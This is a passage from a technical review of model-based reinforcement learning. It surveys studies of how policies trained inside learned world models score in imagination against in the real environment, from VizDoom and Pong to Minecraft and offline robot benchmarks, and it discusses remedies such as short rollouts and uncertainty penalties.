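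A related idea is to require only the accuracy that affects the return. In Jamieson's exact equation for the gap, the model's error matters only through its effect on the average value of the next state. Suppose the robot rolls to the left of two tiles equally far from the dock, and the model predicts the right one. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, but both tiles have the same value, so the predicted return is exactly right. A model that gets all these averages right is *value-equivalent* to the real environment, even if its other predictions are wrong.

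This leaves the model a lot of freedom. In a warehouse with 100 tiles, the prediction for one action in one tile consists of 99 free numbers, and matching one policy's values fixes only one combination of them. Each further policy can fix one more, so after 99 policies with sufficiently different values, the model must be exactly right.

That counting also shows a weakness of the approach, because training in imagination keeps changing the policy, and a model that is value-equivalent for the current policy may be wrong for the next one. A value-equivalent model is also tied to one reward function. Moving the dock changes the value of every tile, whereas a model that predicts where the robot goes remains usable. Nobody knows the true values in advance, so a learner has to match estimates of them. Wei and colleagues nevertheless found that value equivalence was the most common of the four families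 of solutions in their survey. The others correct for differences between the training data and the states the policy visits, derive the model and policy objectives from a single probabilistic problem, or optimise the model directly through the planner.

### Visual quality and task success

Video generation models have usually been judged by how good their output looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better-looking models are more useful. The benchmark puts each model into the same planning loop, in which a basic policy proposes several plans, the model generates a video of each, and a scoring rule picks one for the agent to carry out in a simulator. The four tasks are recognising a partly hidden object, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

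On the recognition task, success was only loosely related to visual quality. It was more closely related to *controllability*, meaning how well the generated images matched what the agent actually saw after taking the same actions. Training on a modest amount of action-labelled data raised the success rate of Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters, from 58.3% to 62.6%. The same training raised the success rate of Stable Video Diffusion, which has 1.5 billion, from 57.7% to 61.0%, higher than that of any open model without this training. However, Runway Gen4, a proprietary generator controlled only by text prompts, had the highest success rate, at 64.8%.

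Zhang and colleagues measure controllability as a prediction error, computed on images with the actions given. Their comparison is therefore evidence against judging a model by how attractive its videos are, not against using prediction error.

The benefit almost disappeared for the robot arm. The basic policy succeeded in 44.5% of attempts without a world model, and the best video model raised this to 46.5%, a difference of about four attempts in 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. The scoring rule also mattered. In the navigation task, replacing a vision-language model with a simple comparison between the predicted image and the goal photograph raised Wan2.1's success rate from 45.1% to 48.6% with no change to the world model. A success rate therefore measures the whole system, and finding out how much the world model contributes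 takes further tests.

### Matching the test to the claim

Prediction error is still useful, though it is more reliable for ruling out a bad model than for ranking two good ones. It doesn't depend on the task and needs only recordings, so an engineer can compute it quickly for every checkpoint, whereas the alternative on a physical robot is thousands of trials. It also exposes broken models quickly. When Singh's model was fed images without the right colour scaling, it had five times the error of assuming that nothing changes.

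In theory, if a model is exactly right about rewards and transitions everywhere, every policy earns the same return in the model as in reality. For a model with errors, Wei and colleagues quote a bound on the difference between the two returns, much like that of Janner and colleagues, with one term for the model's average error on the recorded data and one for the policy shift. The bound is zero only when both terms are, so even perfect predictions on the recorded data do not guarantee equal returns once the policy changes.

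In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers choose the test according to what they claim the model is for. They derive a ladder of eight levels from a survey of recent papers, with higher levels giving more direct evidence that a model is useful for making decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look realistic? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
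| 1 | Does it match held-out recordings? | Prediction error |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by vision-language models |
| 3 | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Tests of contact, depth and object permanence |
| 4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | Changed actions from the same starting point |
| 5 | Does it predict reward and success? | Reward accuracy, error in value |
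| 6 | Does it rank given policies correctly? | Agreement between imagined and real performance |
| 7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Real return of the resulting policy or planner |

Tests at levels 0 to 3 are enough if the only claim is that the model generates plausible video. Claiming that it can evaluate policies requires tests at level 6, and claiming that it can train them requires level 7. The survey found that papers often support these stronger claims with evidence from the lower levels. Yu and colleagues call level 1 a valuable sanity check but note that it measures what happened in the recordings, not what would have happened under other actions.

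Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the levels do not form a strict sequence, since a model can predict images badly and still be useful for planning. LunarLander also fits the levels poorly, because the error in predicted total reward, a level 5 measure, also kept falling while the planner's performance collapsed. Smolyanskiy and Shock computed this error on recorded actions, so a level 5 test probably needs to use the actions of the policy being evaluated to be informative.

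Level 6 has a similar weakness, because a model may rank a fixed set of policies correctly and still give inaccurate returns when an optimiser moves beyond them. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing four kinds of policy: those that collected the data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, some that visit unfamiliar states, and those trained inside the model. For the last kind, they propose reporting the gap between imagined and real return, which they call the *exploitability gap*.

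## Policies trained inside a model and tested outside it

The most direct way to measure the gap is to train a policy in a world model and compare its imagined score with its score in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost every wrong model ranks some policies in the wrong order, but only this kind of experiment can show whether training produces a policy whose imagined score is too high. Few studies report both scores, and their results range from almost no gap to a fifty-fold overestimate.

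### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber ran the oldest of these experiments. In their VizDoom task, the agent's score is the number of steps, out of 2,100, that it survives the monsters' fireballs. The task counts as solved at an average of 750 steps over 100 games. A random policy survives 210 steps.

In early runs, the controller kept the imagined monsters from firing during some rollouts, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in a certain way. The real game doesn't work like this. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the behaviour partly to the controller's input, which includes the model's hidden state, the memory from which the model computes its next prediction. A person playing the real game sees only the screen, whereas the controller could learn which of its moves changed this memory in its favour.

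Their model is random, and a setting called the *temperature*, τ, let them adjust how random. The model predicts the next state as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, picks one according to their weights, and draws a point from it. Different members of the mixture can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding still. At τ = 1, the model samples from the distributions it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely member of the mixture, and higher ones give unlikely members more weight and scatter the points more widely.

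The usual formula raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An event with a 5% chance at τ = 1 has a 7% chance at τ = 1.15, a 0.3% chance at τ = 0.5, and about a one in six trillion chance at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
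| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost the whole game in the model but did no better than a random policy in the real environment. At τ = 0.1, the model never produced a fireball, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy earned a perfect score and the controller had nothing to learn from. The missing fireballs explain the gap of almost 1,900 steps between survival in the model and in the real environment. This fault differs from the vanishing-fireball trick, which only works in a model where monsters fire.

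A higher temperature helps with both faults. It brings the fireballs back, and it makes the trick unreliable because the sequence of moves depends on one exact response from the model. It also makes the model harder than the game, since fireballs follow less predictable paths and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 therefore survived longer in the real game than in the model. At τ = 1.30 the model was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its real scores varied less from game to game.

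Choosing the temperature by imagined score would have meant picking 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Over the five settings, the rank correlation between imagined and real score is −0.7. Finding the right temperature required testing in the real game. Since 1,092 is the best of five results, a fresh test might give a slightly lower score. Its lead over τ = 1 is about three standard errors, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain it. But there was only one controller per temperature, so another round of training could change the order.

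### Imagined rewards in a maze

A gap can also widen steadily during training. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) measured this for DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The reward is sparse, and the agent almost never earned any. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Environment steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored real experience | KL term |
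|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 0.15 |

The imagined reward was 50 times the real one at both 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and about 67 times at 300,000 and 400,000. The difference between them grew throughout, from 0.10 to 1.47. The real reward is an average over stored experience, some of it from older versions of the policy, but reward also stayed below 0.05 in separate test runs of the current policy.

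The probable cause is that the reward model learned almost entirely from zero rewards. Suppose it predicts a small reward in some latent state that real experience never reaches. The recordings contain nothing to correct this error, so the policy learns in imagination to head for that state. In the real maze the policy ends up somewhere else, and the new recordings again contain nothing to correct the error. Khassanov's control experiment fits this account, since the gap stayed below 0.05 on a version of the maze with dense rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback.

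The KL term in the last column is part of Dreamer's training loss. For each recorded step, the model computes a distribution over the latent state twice, once with the real observation and once by prediction alone, and the KL term measures how far the two distributions differ. A falling value normally looks like progress because it means the observation adds less to the model's prediction. Here it fell by 85% while the gap opened. Khassanov reports a correlation of −0.91 between the KL term and the gap, with the KL term changing about 50,000 steps earlier, and proposes using the term as an early warning.

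That number overstates the evidence for a warning signal. One curve falls throughout training while the other rises, and any two such curves correlate strongly. The six averages in the table already give −0.86 with no time lag. A better test would need runs in which the KL term falls and no gap follows. Khassanov also proposes three remedies, but the 14-fold reduction claimed for them together was predicted by calculation, not measured.

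### False points in Pong

In a November 2026 revision of their work on finding harmful errors, Li and colleagues added tests on learned world models, including DIAMOND, which generates the frames of Atari games and comes with a policy trained inside it. They ran that policy on Pong, both in the model and in the real game, starting from the same four frames, with 48 random seeds.

The model overestimated the policy's score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps, 5.8 after 500, 11.9 after 1,000 and 23.9 after 2,000, although a perfect game is worth only 21. It overestimated the score on 16 of the 48 seeds at 100 steps and on all 48 at 2,000, and never underestimated it. The error grew almost linearly, by about 12 points per 1,000 steps. The model therefore seems to add false points at a steady rate, without the accelerating growth in score error that compounding would cause in an unstable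 system.

Some of the false points come from single wrong transitions. In one rollout, the model showed the ball passing the opponent at step 66, which gave the agent a point. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's prediction at step 61 with the real transition, the predicted score matched the real one again. They repeated this for all 14 rollouts whose scores differed within the first 100 steps, and each needed between one and seven replacements, 2.7 on average. Choosing the steps by the error in the predicted image took 6.0 replacements on average, though with 14 rollouts the difference could be chance. So even if a learned model is slightly wrong in every frame, most of its error in the score can come from a few transitions, at least over short stretches.

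The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the real game in this test used "sticky actions", repeating the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each step. DIAMOND and its policy had learned from a version without them. A policy that relies on precisely timed actions would therefore have scored higher in even a perfect model of the original game than in this test. All 48 seeds test one policy in one model, so they show a consistent bias for that policy but do not separate the effect of training in the model from the effect of the changed game.

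A planner used the second model, LeWorldModel, to try to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. The planner failed in 23 of 30 attempts, and the model had predicted success in 21 of those failures.

### A ten-hero game played mostly in imagination

Kieto's battle game is a much longer task than most. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers march along three lanes, with 22 towers in their way. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, and a game that reaches 6,000 steps does not count as a win. Kieto's policy controls all five heroes on one team and plays against a trained policy that comes with the game.

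The world model has only 0.66 million parameters and predicts the attributes of all 206 units, such as position, health and cooldowns, instead of images. Hand-written rules determine when new creeps appear and what a hero's level is worth. The model learned everything else, including movement, damage, healing and deaths, starting with 2,000 games played by the built-in policy, scripted bots and random players. The policy trained entirely inside the model, in episodes of 1,400 steps. Kieto used real games only to supply data for the model and to choose which versions of the policy to keep.

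Because those choices depended on real games, Kieto kept separate games for reporting. Every new version of the policy played 60 games per side, promising ones played 300 more, and two further sets of 300 were not used for any decision. One version won 45% of the first set but 34% of the reserved games, and the final version won 74% of the games used to approve it but 70.2% of the reserved ones. The optimiser's curse therefore also appeared in the real game when the same games were used both to choose a policy and to score it.

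The next table gives the wins of one representative policy per stage, playing on the side called radiant.

| Stage, each adding to the one before | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0% |
| Training in the model with the game's own reward and short episodes | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for gaining experience, more reward for intermediate goals | 33.7% |
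| Dyna loop | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and an anchor that holds the policy near the best earlier version | 70.2% |

The largest single improvement came when Kieto changed the reward. The model gave too much reward for experience, the points a hero collects to become stronger, and halving that reward reduced how much the policy could gain from this error. Each stage is a separate run with its own length and seed, so the differences between stages don't isolate the effect of each change.

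Kieto's policy won no games when it played dire, the other side of the map. The built-in policy also won none as dire against itself, so the game strongly favours radiant and a score of zero is weak evidence of how well a policy plays. The length of the losses is more informative. As dire, the built-in policy lasted about 2,270 steps, Kieto's about 1,290 and an untrained policy about 1,090, so training in the model had taught Kieto's policy very little about defending.

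The 70.2% also doesn't mean that the policy is better than its opponent, because the built-in policy won all of its radiant games, in less than half the time.

### Why the collapses were invisible in the model

Before Kieto added the anchor, training repeatedly collapsed. Two runs, with learning rates that differed by a factor of six, rose to about 30 wins in 60 radiant games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The two runs needed nine restarts between them. The lower learning rate made each update a third of the size, but the collapses took no more updates than at the higher rate.

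Kieto correlated the real win rate with every measure the model produced during the slower run. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure has a perfect positive linear relation to the real win rate, and 0 would mean that it has no linear relation to it.

| Measured in the model | Correlation with real wins | Measured in the real game | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.23 | Kills | 0.84 |
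| Experience gained | 0.29 | Deaths | 0.82 |
| Deaths | 0.16 | | |
| Own towers | −0.10 | | |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 | | |

In the real game, kills and deaths both fell and games ran to the time limit, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights scored well in the model because the reward included a penalty for dying, and safe ways of gaining experience were rewarded more than they should have been.

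Two other features of the set-up probably hid the problem. In a later check, the model produced fewer than half as many hero deaths as the real game, so a policy that stopped fighting would have changed the model's death count only a little. Imagined episodes also lasted 1,400 steps, while the final policy's radiant games averaged about 5,540, so an episode could end long before it became clear that the team would never win.

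A more general reason is that every number in the left half of the table comes from the model alone. Training pushes the imagined return up whether the real return is rising or falling, so the imagined return can't be used to tell which is happening. Kieto's other in-model measures depended on the same faulty predictions. However, the study used only one model, so it could not test ensemble disagreement as a signal, and its correlations come from a single run.

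Kieto restarted training from the same policy with one change at a time to find out what stopped the collapses. Removing a bonus for random behaviour made no difference. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and the anchor prevented it. The test used one seed per change.

### The anchor and the loop

The anchor is a copy of the version of the policy that has done best in real games. The training loss includes a penalty of 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor's action probabilities and the current policy's, which discourages the policy from drifting far from behaviour that has worked. A version that matches the anchor on the 60 regular games plays 300 new games per side, and replaces the anchor if it wins at least nine more as radiant. Nine wins is about one standard error, so an equally good version could sometimes pass by luck,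 but the reserved games confirm that the changes together produced a real improvement. The anchor was replaced four times in 69 updates, and the win rate rose from 53% to 70%.

The Dyna loop ran four processes at once. One trained the world model continuously, taking a quarter of each batch from the policy's 100 most recent real games, and published a new copy about every seven minutes. A second trained the policy in the latest copy. A third played the newest policy against the built-in opponent and sent the recordings to the first process as training data. A fourth ran the 60 evaluation games per side.

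The loop was necessary because the original model had learned from other players' games. On those games, it predicted tower falls at the right rate, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. To test the models on states the final policy reaches, Kieto collected 100 new games of that policy after saving all the models, so none had trained on them. On these games, only 29% of the original model's predicted tower falls happened. The next table shows each model's error after 200 steps as a multiple of the no-change error.

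| World model | Hero position | Hero health | Tower health | Predicted tower falls per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0.80 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| After the first round | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| After continuous training | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

The original model's errors favoured the policy because towers fell too easily in the model. The loop removed most of that bias, but the final model's error in tower health was still only 12% lower than the error from predicting no change.

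Smolyanskiy and Shock's LunarLander runs showed that better predictions need not produce a better policy, so Kieto tested the effect on the policy separately. Starting from the policy that won 53% of the reserved games, Kieto ran the same training recipe for 40 updates in the original model and in the improved model from the loop, with both models frozen and two seeds for each. The win rate fell to 49.0% for policies trained in the original model and rose to 58.2% for those trained in the improved one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

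This is the best evidence in the study that the quality of the model on the policy's own states affects real performance, because nothing else changed. The interval accounts for luck in the 600 test games per model but not for differences between training runs, of which there were only two per model. The full loop scored another 12 points higher, at 70.2%, but it also had a model that kept improving, a moving anchor, four times as many processors and more updates, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

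### Habits that match the model's errors

Kieto also compared the model's events with real ones on the policy's own games, counting a match when the same hero was involved within four steps. The second column gives the number of model events per real event. A value of 1 means that the model has the right number of events, even if it puts them in the wrong places.

| Event | In the model, per real event | Real events matched | Kieto's policy in real games | Built-in policy |
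|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 35% | Destroys 10 towers per game | 6 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 20% | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 0% | A stun comes before 7% of kills | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | 3% | Each area heal reaches 0.13 allies | 0.83 |

The policy's strengths and weaknesses match those of the model. It spreads its heroes over the whole map, keeps pressure on every lane and lets the creeps do most of the damage to the towers. But heroes survive fights in the model that would kill them in the real game, and the policy takes too many risks. The model has almost no stuns and puts heals at the wrong moments, and the policy rarely uses either to help a teammate. Its heroes have at least two others close by only 9% of the time, against 54% for the built-in policy, which marches all five down the middle lane. The creep waves that the learned policy relies on come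 from rules Kieto wrote by hand, so part of its strength depends on those rules.

Kieto concludes that the accuracy of the model limits the policy's skill at each game mechanic, but calls this an inference that still needs an experiment. One test would be to improve the model's stuns and check whether the policy starts to use them. Two observations only partly fit this conclusion. The policy uses abilities about as often as the built-in one, although the model produces twice as many ability uses as it should. The policy from before the loop also played in much the same way, so repairing the model made the strategy work better without changing it. The behaviour figures come from 20 games per policy.

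The study is limited by its single opponent, its use of one seed for each main training run, and its choice of the final policy as the best of 13 that Kieto scored on the reserved games. However, the second reserved set gave nearly the same result as the first (69.3% and 71.0%). The project also used about 0.2 billion real steps against 0.5 billion imagined ones, so it saved little real experience.

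### Agents that transferred

DreamerV3, the algorithm that failed in Khassanov's maze, also has some of the strongest results in the field. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that it beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Every agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps.

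Those are steps in the real game, about 1,400 hours of play. The policy learned in imagination, but its play in the real game kept giving the world model new data, as in Kieto's loop. This reliance on the agent's own play probably also explains how the same algorithm could fail in the maze. New data can correct a false reward only if the agent reaches the states where the model predicts it, or finds enough true rewards for the model to learn what they look like. An agent that never gets near the goal collects neither kind of evidence. The diamond results are scores from the real game, so they show that the policies transferred, but not how accurate the imagined scores were.

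Dreamer 4 is the harder test because its agent learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues tested it in the real game over 1,000 episodes of an hour each. Each episode took place in a randomly generated world, and the agent started with no items.

The agent obtained every item up to a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is based on seven successes in 1,000 episodes and has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained to imitate the same players obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

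The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4's policy before and after training in imagination. Both versions use the same world model, but the earlier one had only learned to imitate the players. Training in imagination raised success rates and shortened the time to reach each item, and the improvement was larger for the more difficult items. So the world model's errors did not cancel out what the policy learned in imagination.

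Three design choices probably kept the policy from exploiting the model:

- The loss includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. This works like Kieto's anchor, except that it never moves and no real games went into choosing it.
- The policy update uses only the sign of each imagined advantage, meaning whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and ignores its size. A wildly overestimated reward therefore counts no more than a slightly overestimated one.
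- The dynamics part of the model trained on a representative sample of the recordings. The researchers kept the clips in which players succeed at a task out of this part, because a model trained on mostly successful play would predict success too often.

The task was also less demanding for the model than its length suggests. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to reach a diamond, but Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps covers about 17 seconds at the game's 20 steps per second. During the test, a fixed list of prompts led the agent from one intermediate task to the next, so the policy only had to do well at a series of short tasks, without planning the whole route in the model.

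Hafner and colleagues also tested the model without a policy, by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. This test is stricter than comparing videos because the person chooses the actions. But a policy in training effectively searches for model errors that increase its reward, which a person trying to build a wall does not do. The researchers say the model is far from a full copy of the game. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes become unclear or change.

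Dreamer 4 reports no imagined score to compare with its score in the real environment, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its results do show that training in the model improved the policy's real performance, which is what matters in practice.

*Dream-MPC* does compare the two returns and finds only small differences on the pendulum task described earlier. The comparison used Dreamer's world model, with which the agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task. The small difference shows that the model correctly predicted a weak performance. It is less informative about whether the model would overrate a strong policy, or about harder tasks.

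The same paper examined a harder task, making a simulated dog with 38 controllable joints run, and measured errors in the learned value functions. In TD-MPC2, one of the planning agents the paper builds on, the value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. BMPC, another of these agents, used five value functions to estimate the same return, and greater disagreement among them went with lower real return. The rank correlation was −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 when the planner improved its actions. But in the driving study by Kwon and colleagues, disagreement within an ensemble gave no indication of missing obstacles, so a signal that works on one system may fail on another.

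The paper then used the value functions of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner to evaluate BMPC's policy, which performs much better. Their estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode, because their training had never included actions that good. BMPC's policy was trained separately from these value functions and was underrated, whereas the policies in the Pong, maze and ten-hero studies were trained inside the models that overrated them.

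## What the remedies reveal about the causes

Distribution shift, compounding error and model exploitation can all lower a policy's real return, and measuring the gap does not show which of them was responsible. Remedies give better evidence, because if a remedy acts on one suspected cause and the real return rises, that cause was probably doing harm. But a remedy can also work for a reason its designers did not intend. Researchers can check for this by removing the suspected cause in another way and seeing whether training still needs the remedy. When they did this for one widely used remedy, the result contradicted the accepted explanation.

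### Short rollouts

The bounds on the gap grow with every step that a rollout spends in the model, which is a reason to keep rollouts short. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the algorithm of Janner and colleagues, does this in a loop:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven neural networks on all the real experience so far. Given a state and an action, each network outputs an average and a spread for the next state and the reward.
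2. It takes one step in the real environment with the current policy and stores the result.
3. It draws 400 states at random from the stored real experience and runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each. One of the seven networks, picked at random, makes each prediction.
4. It updates the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function.
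5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 real steps, then returns to step 1.

With k = 15, this produces 6,000 imagined steps for every real one. Switching networks also makes it harder for the policy to exploit model errors, because an error in one network may be absent from the network that makes the next prediction.

Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. With 500-step rollouts, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning, as expected if errors compound. At 200 steps, the model was still accurate enough to use, but the policy did worse than with shorter rollouts.

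One-step rollouts, which cannot compound errors or look far ahead, kept much of the benefit of the best rollout schedule. Much of the model's usefulness must therefore have come from predicting what would happen if the current policy acted in a state that an older policy had recorded. The large number of policy updates does not explain the gain, because soft actor-critic learned only slightly faster than usual when Janner and colleagues gave it equally many updates without any model data. With the model, a four-legged robot needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that soft actor-critic alone reached after 3 million.

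Janner and colleagues tested for exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in the model and in the real environment. The two returns were highly correlated, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. They attribute this to the short rollouts. The comparison does not isolate their effect, though, because the algorithm also retrains the model on the newest policy's data every 1,000 steps and keeps switching between the networks in its ensemble.

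### Stopping where the ensemble disagrees

In MBPO, an engineer sets the rollout length for each task in advance. Rollouts stayed at one step throughout training on three of the six benchmark tasks and grew to 15 or 25 steps on the other three. At any point in training, the rollout length is the same from every starting state, although a model may stay accurate for 20 steps from one state and become inaccurate after two from another.

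In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) therefore let rollouts vary in length. At every imagined step, their algorithm, MACURA, measures how much the predictions of each pair of networks differ and averages over the pairs. If the average exceeds a threshold, the algorithm discards the step and ends the rollout. Otherwise the rollout continues, up to ten steps.

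MACURA adjusts the threshold during training. Every rollout starts from a real state, so disagreement at the first step shows how uncertain the model currently is in familiar states. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of this disagreement, averages it over all rounds so far and multiplies it by a scaling factor that the engineer chooses. The threshold starts high, when rough data are good enough to learn from, and falls as the policy needs more precise predictions.

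On most of the simulated robots, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and reached higher returns. It also often outperformed soft actor-critic, which model-based methods had struggled to do. Part of MACURA's lead came from how it explored. It added random noise to its actions in the real environment, whereas MBPO added none, and it did much worse on the humanoid robot when Frauenknecht and colleagues removed the noise.

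The study's most useful evidence about causes comes from varying the scaling factor. Learning became unstable with a loose threshold, as expected if the policy exploits model errors, but also with a very strict one that admitted only the most reliable predictions. If model error were the only problem, a strict threshold should at worst have slowed learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the strict threshold left too narrow a range of imagined states and that the value function overfitted to them, but they did not test this.

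### Making doubtful regions unattractive

An agent that learns only from recordings, a setting called offline reinforcement learning, cannot correct its model by collecting new data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, approached this by lowering the reward wherever the model might be wrong. They start from the same exact equation for the gap as Jamieson. Since nobody knows the true values in that equation, they replace each model error's effect on the next state's value with an upper limit. Let u(s, a) be a number at least as large as the model's one-step error for that state and action, and let c be the largest change in value that one unit of error can cause. The policy then trains in the model on a reduced reward:

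r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a), where λ = γc

Under these assumptions, a policy's return on the reduced rewards never exceeds its real return, so raising the reduced return raises a guaranteed minimum for the real one. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's real return is at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty that the other policy encounters in the model. If a good policy stays close to the recordings, where the model's uncertainty is low, the resulting policy's real return therefore can't fall far below that policy's.

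In the warehouse, no value can exceed 1, so λ is 0.95. The model's error on the wet tile is 0.75, so the penalty for crossing it is 0.71. Discounted to the start, the penalty takes at least 0.43 off the shortcut's imagined return of 0.60, leaving at most 0.17. The robot would therefore choose the outer aisle, which has a return of 0.36.

This works only if u is large on the wet tile, and nobody has a reliable way to compute such a number for a neural network. Yu and colleagues use an ensemble and set u to the largest spread that any of its networks predicts for the next state. They note that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune. The theoretical value of λ would be too large for many tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99 in general, so a one-step error of 1% would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. Later methods usually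 measure how much the networks disagree, according to the general text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both versions would probably miss the wet tile, because networks trained on dry floor agree with one another there.

Yu and colleagues compared their penalised method with plain MBPO on 12 sets of recordings of the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the penalty raised the average from 23.5 to 36.7 and helped on 11 of the 12 sets. The exception was Hopper's "medium-expert" set, half of which came from an expert. The penalised method scored 24 there, compared with 56 for plain MBPO and 112 for simple imitation of the recordings. It was also weak on recordings from a single mediocre policy, perhaps because the actions in them vary too little to teach a model that generalises.

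A policy trained with a penalty can still learn behaviour that goes beyond the recordings. In one test, the recordings came from a HalfCheetah learning to run, and the researchers changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, plain MBPO reached 2,971 and the penalised version reached 4,017.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classes each state-action pair as known if the ensemble's predictions for it are close together, and as unknown otherwise. In the model, any unknown pair leads to an extra state named HALT, which the agent cannot leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. The design resembles Kearns and Singh's merged state for unexplored regions, but MOReL uses it to discourage the agent from visiting those regions. MOReL matched or beat every earlier method on 12 of 20 sets of recordings,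 while the best earlier method did so on five. One disadvantage, as Yu and colleagues point out, is that the policy can never take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

Both papers attribute their results to model error. Penalties of this kind remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for instance, combines one with a different policy-training algorithm. If the model-error explanation is right, the method should find the best policy when the model is perfect and there is no uncertainty, as Yu and colleagues point out.

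### A perfect model that broke training

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested that prediction by replacing the learned model in MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time, with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. With no model uncertainty, the penalty was zero everywhere. The table gives average scores over six random seeds.

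| Robot | Recordings | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |

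Removing all model error cut the average score from 96.7 to 38.5. The result applies to the whole family, including MOPO and MOReL, because with zero uncertainty these methods all reduce to the same training on short rollouts. The score fell much less on HalfCheetah than on the other two robots, so the size of the drop depends on the task. Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model with the true dynamics in varying proportions on Walker2d. MOPO's score collapsed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned the penalty weight.

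A perfect model has no gap for the policy to exploit, yet training with one still often produced a nearly useless policy. The fault must therefore lie in the training procedure, and the penalties had been masking it.

### States at the edge of reach

The fault comes from combining short rollouts with a learned value function. Soft actor-critic estimates Q(s, a), the return after taking action a in state s, by repeated updates of the form

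Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

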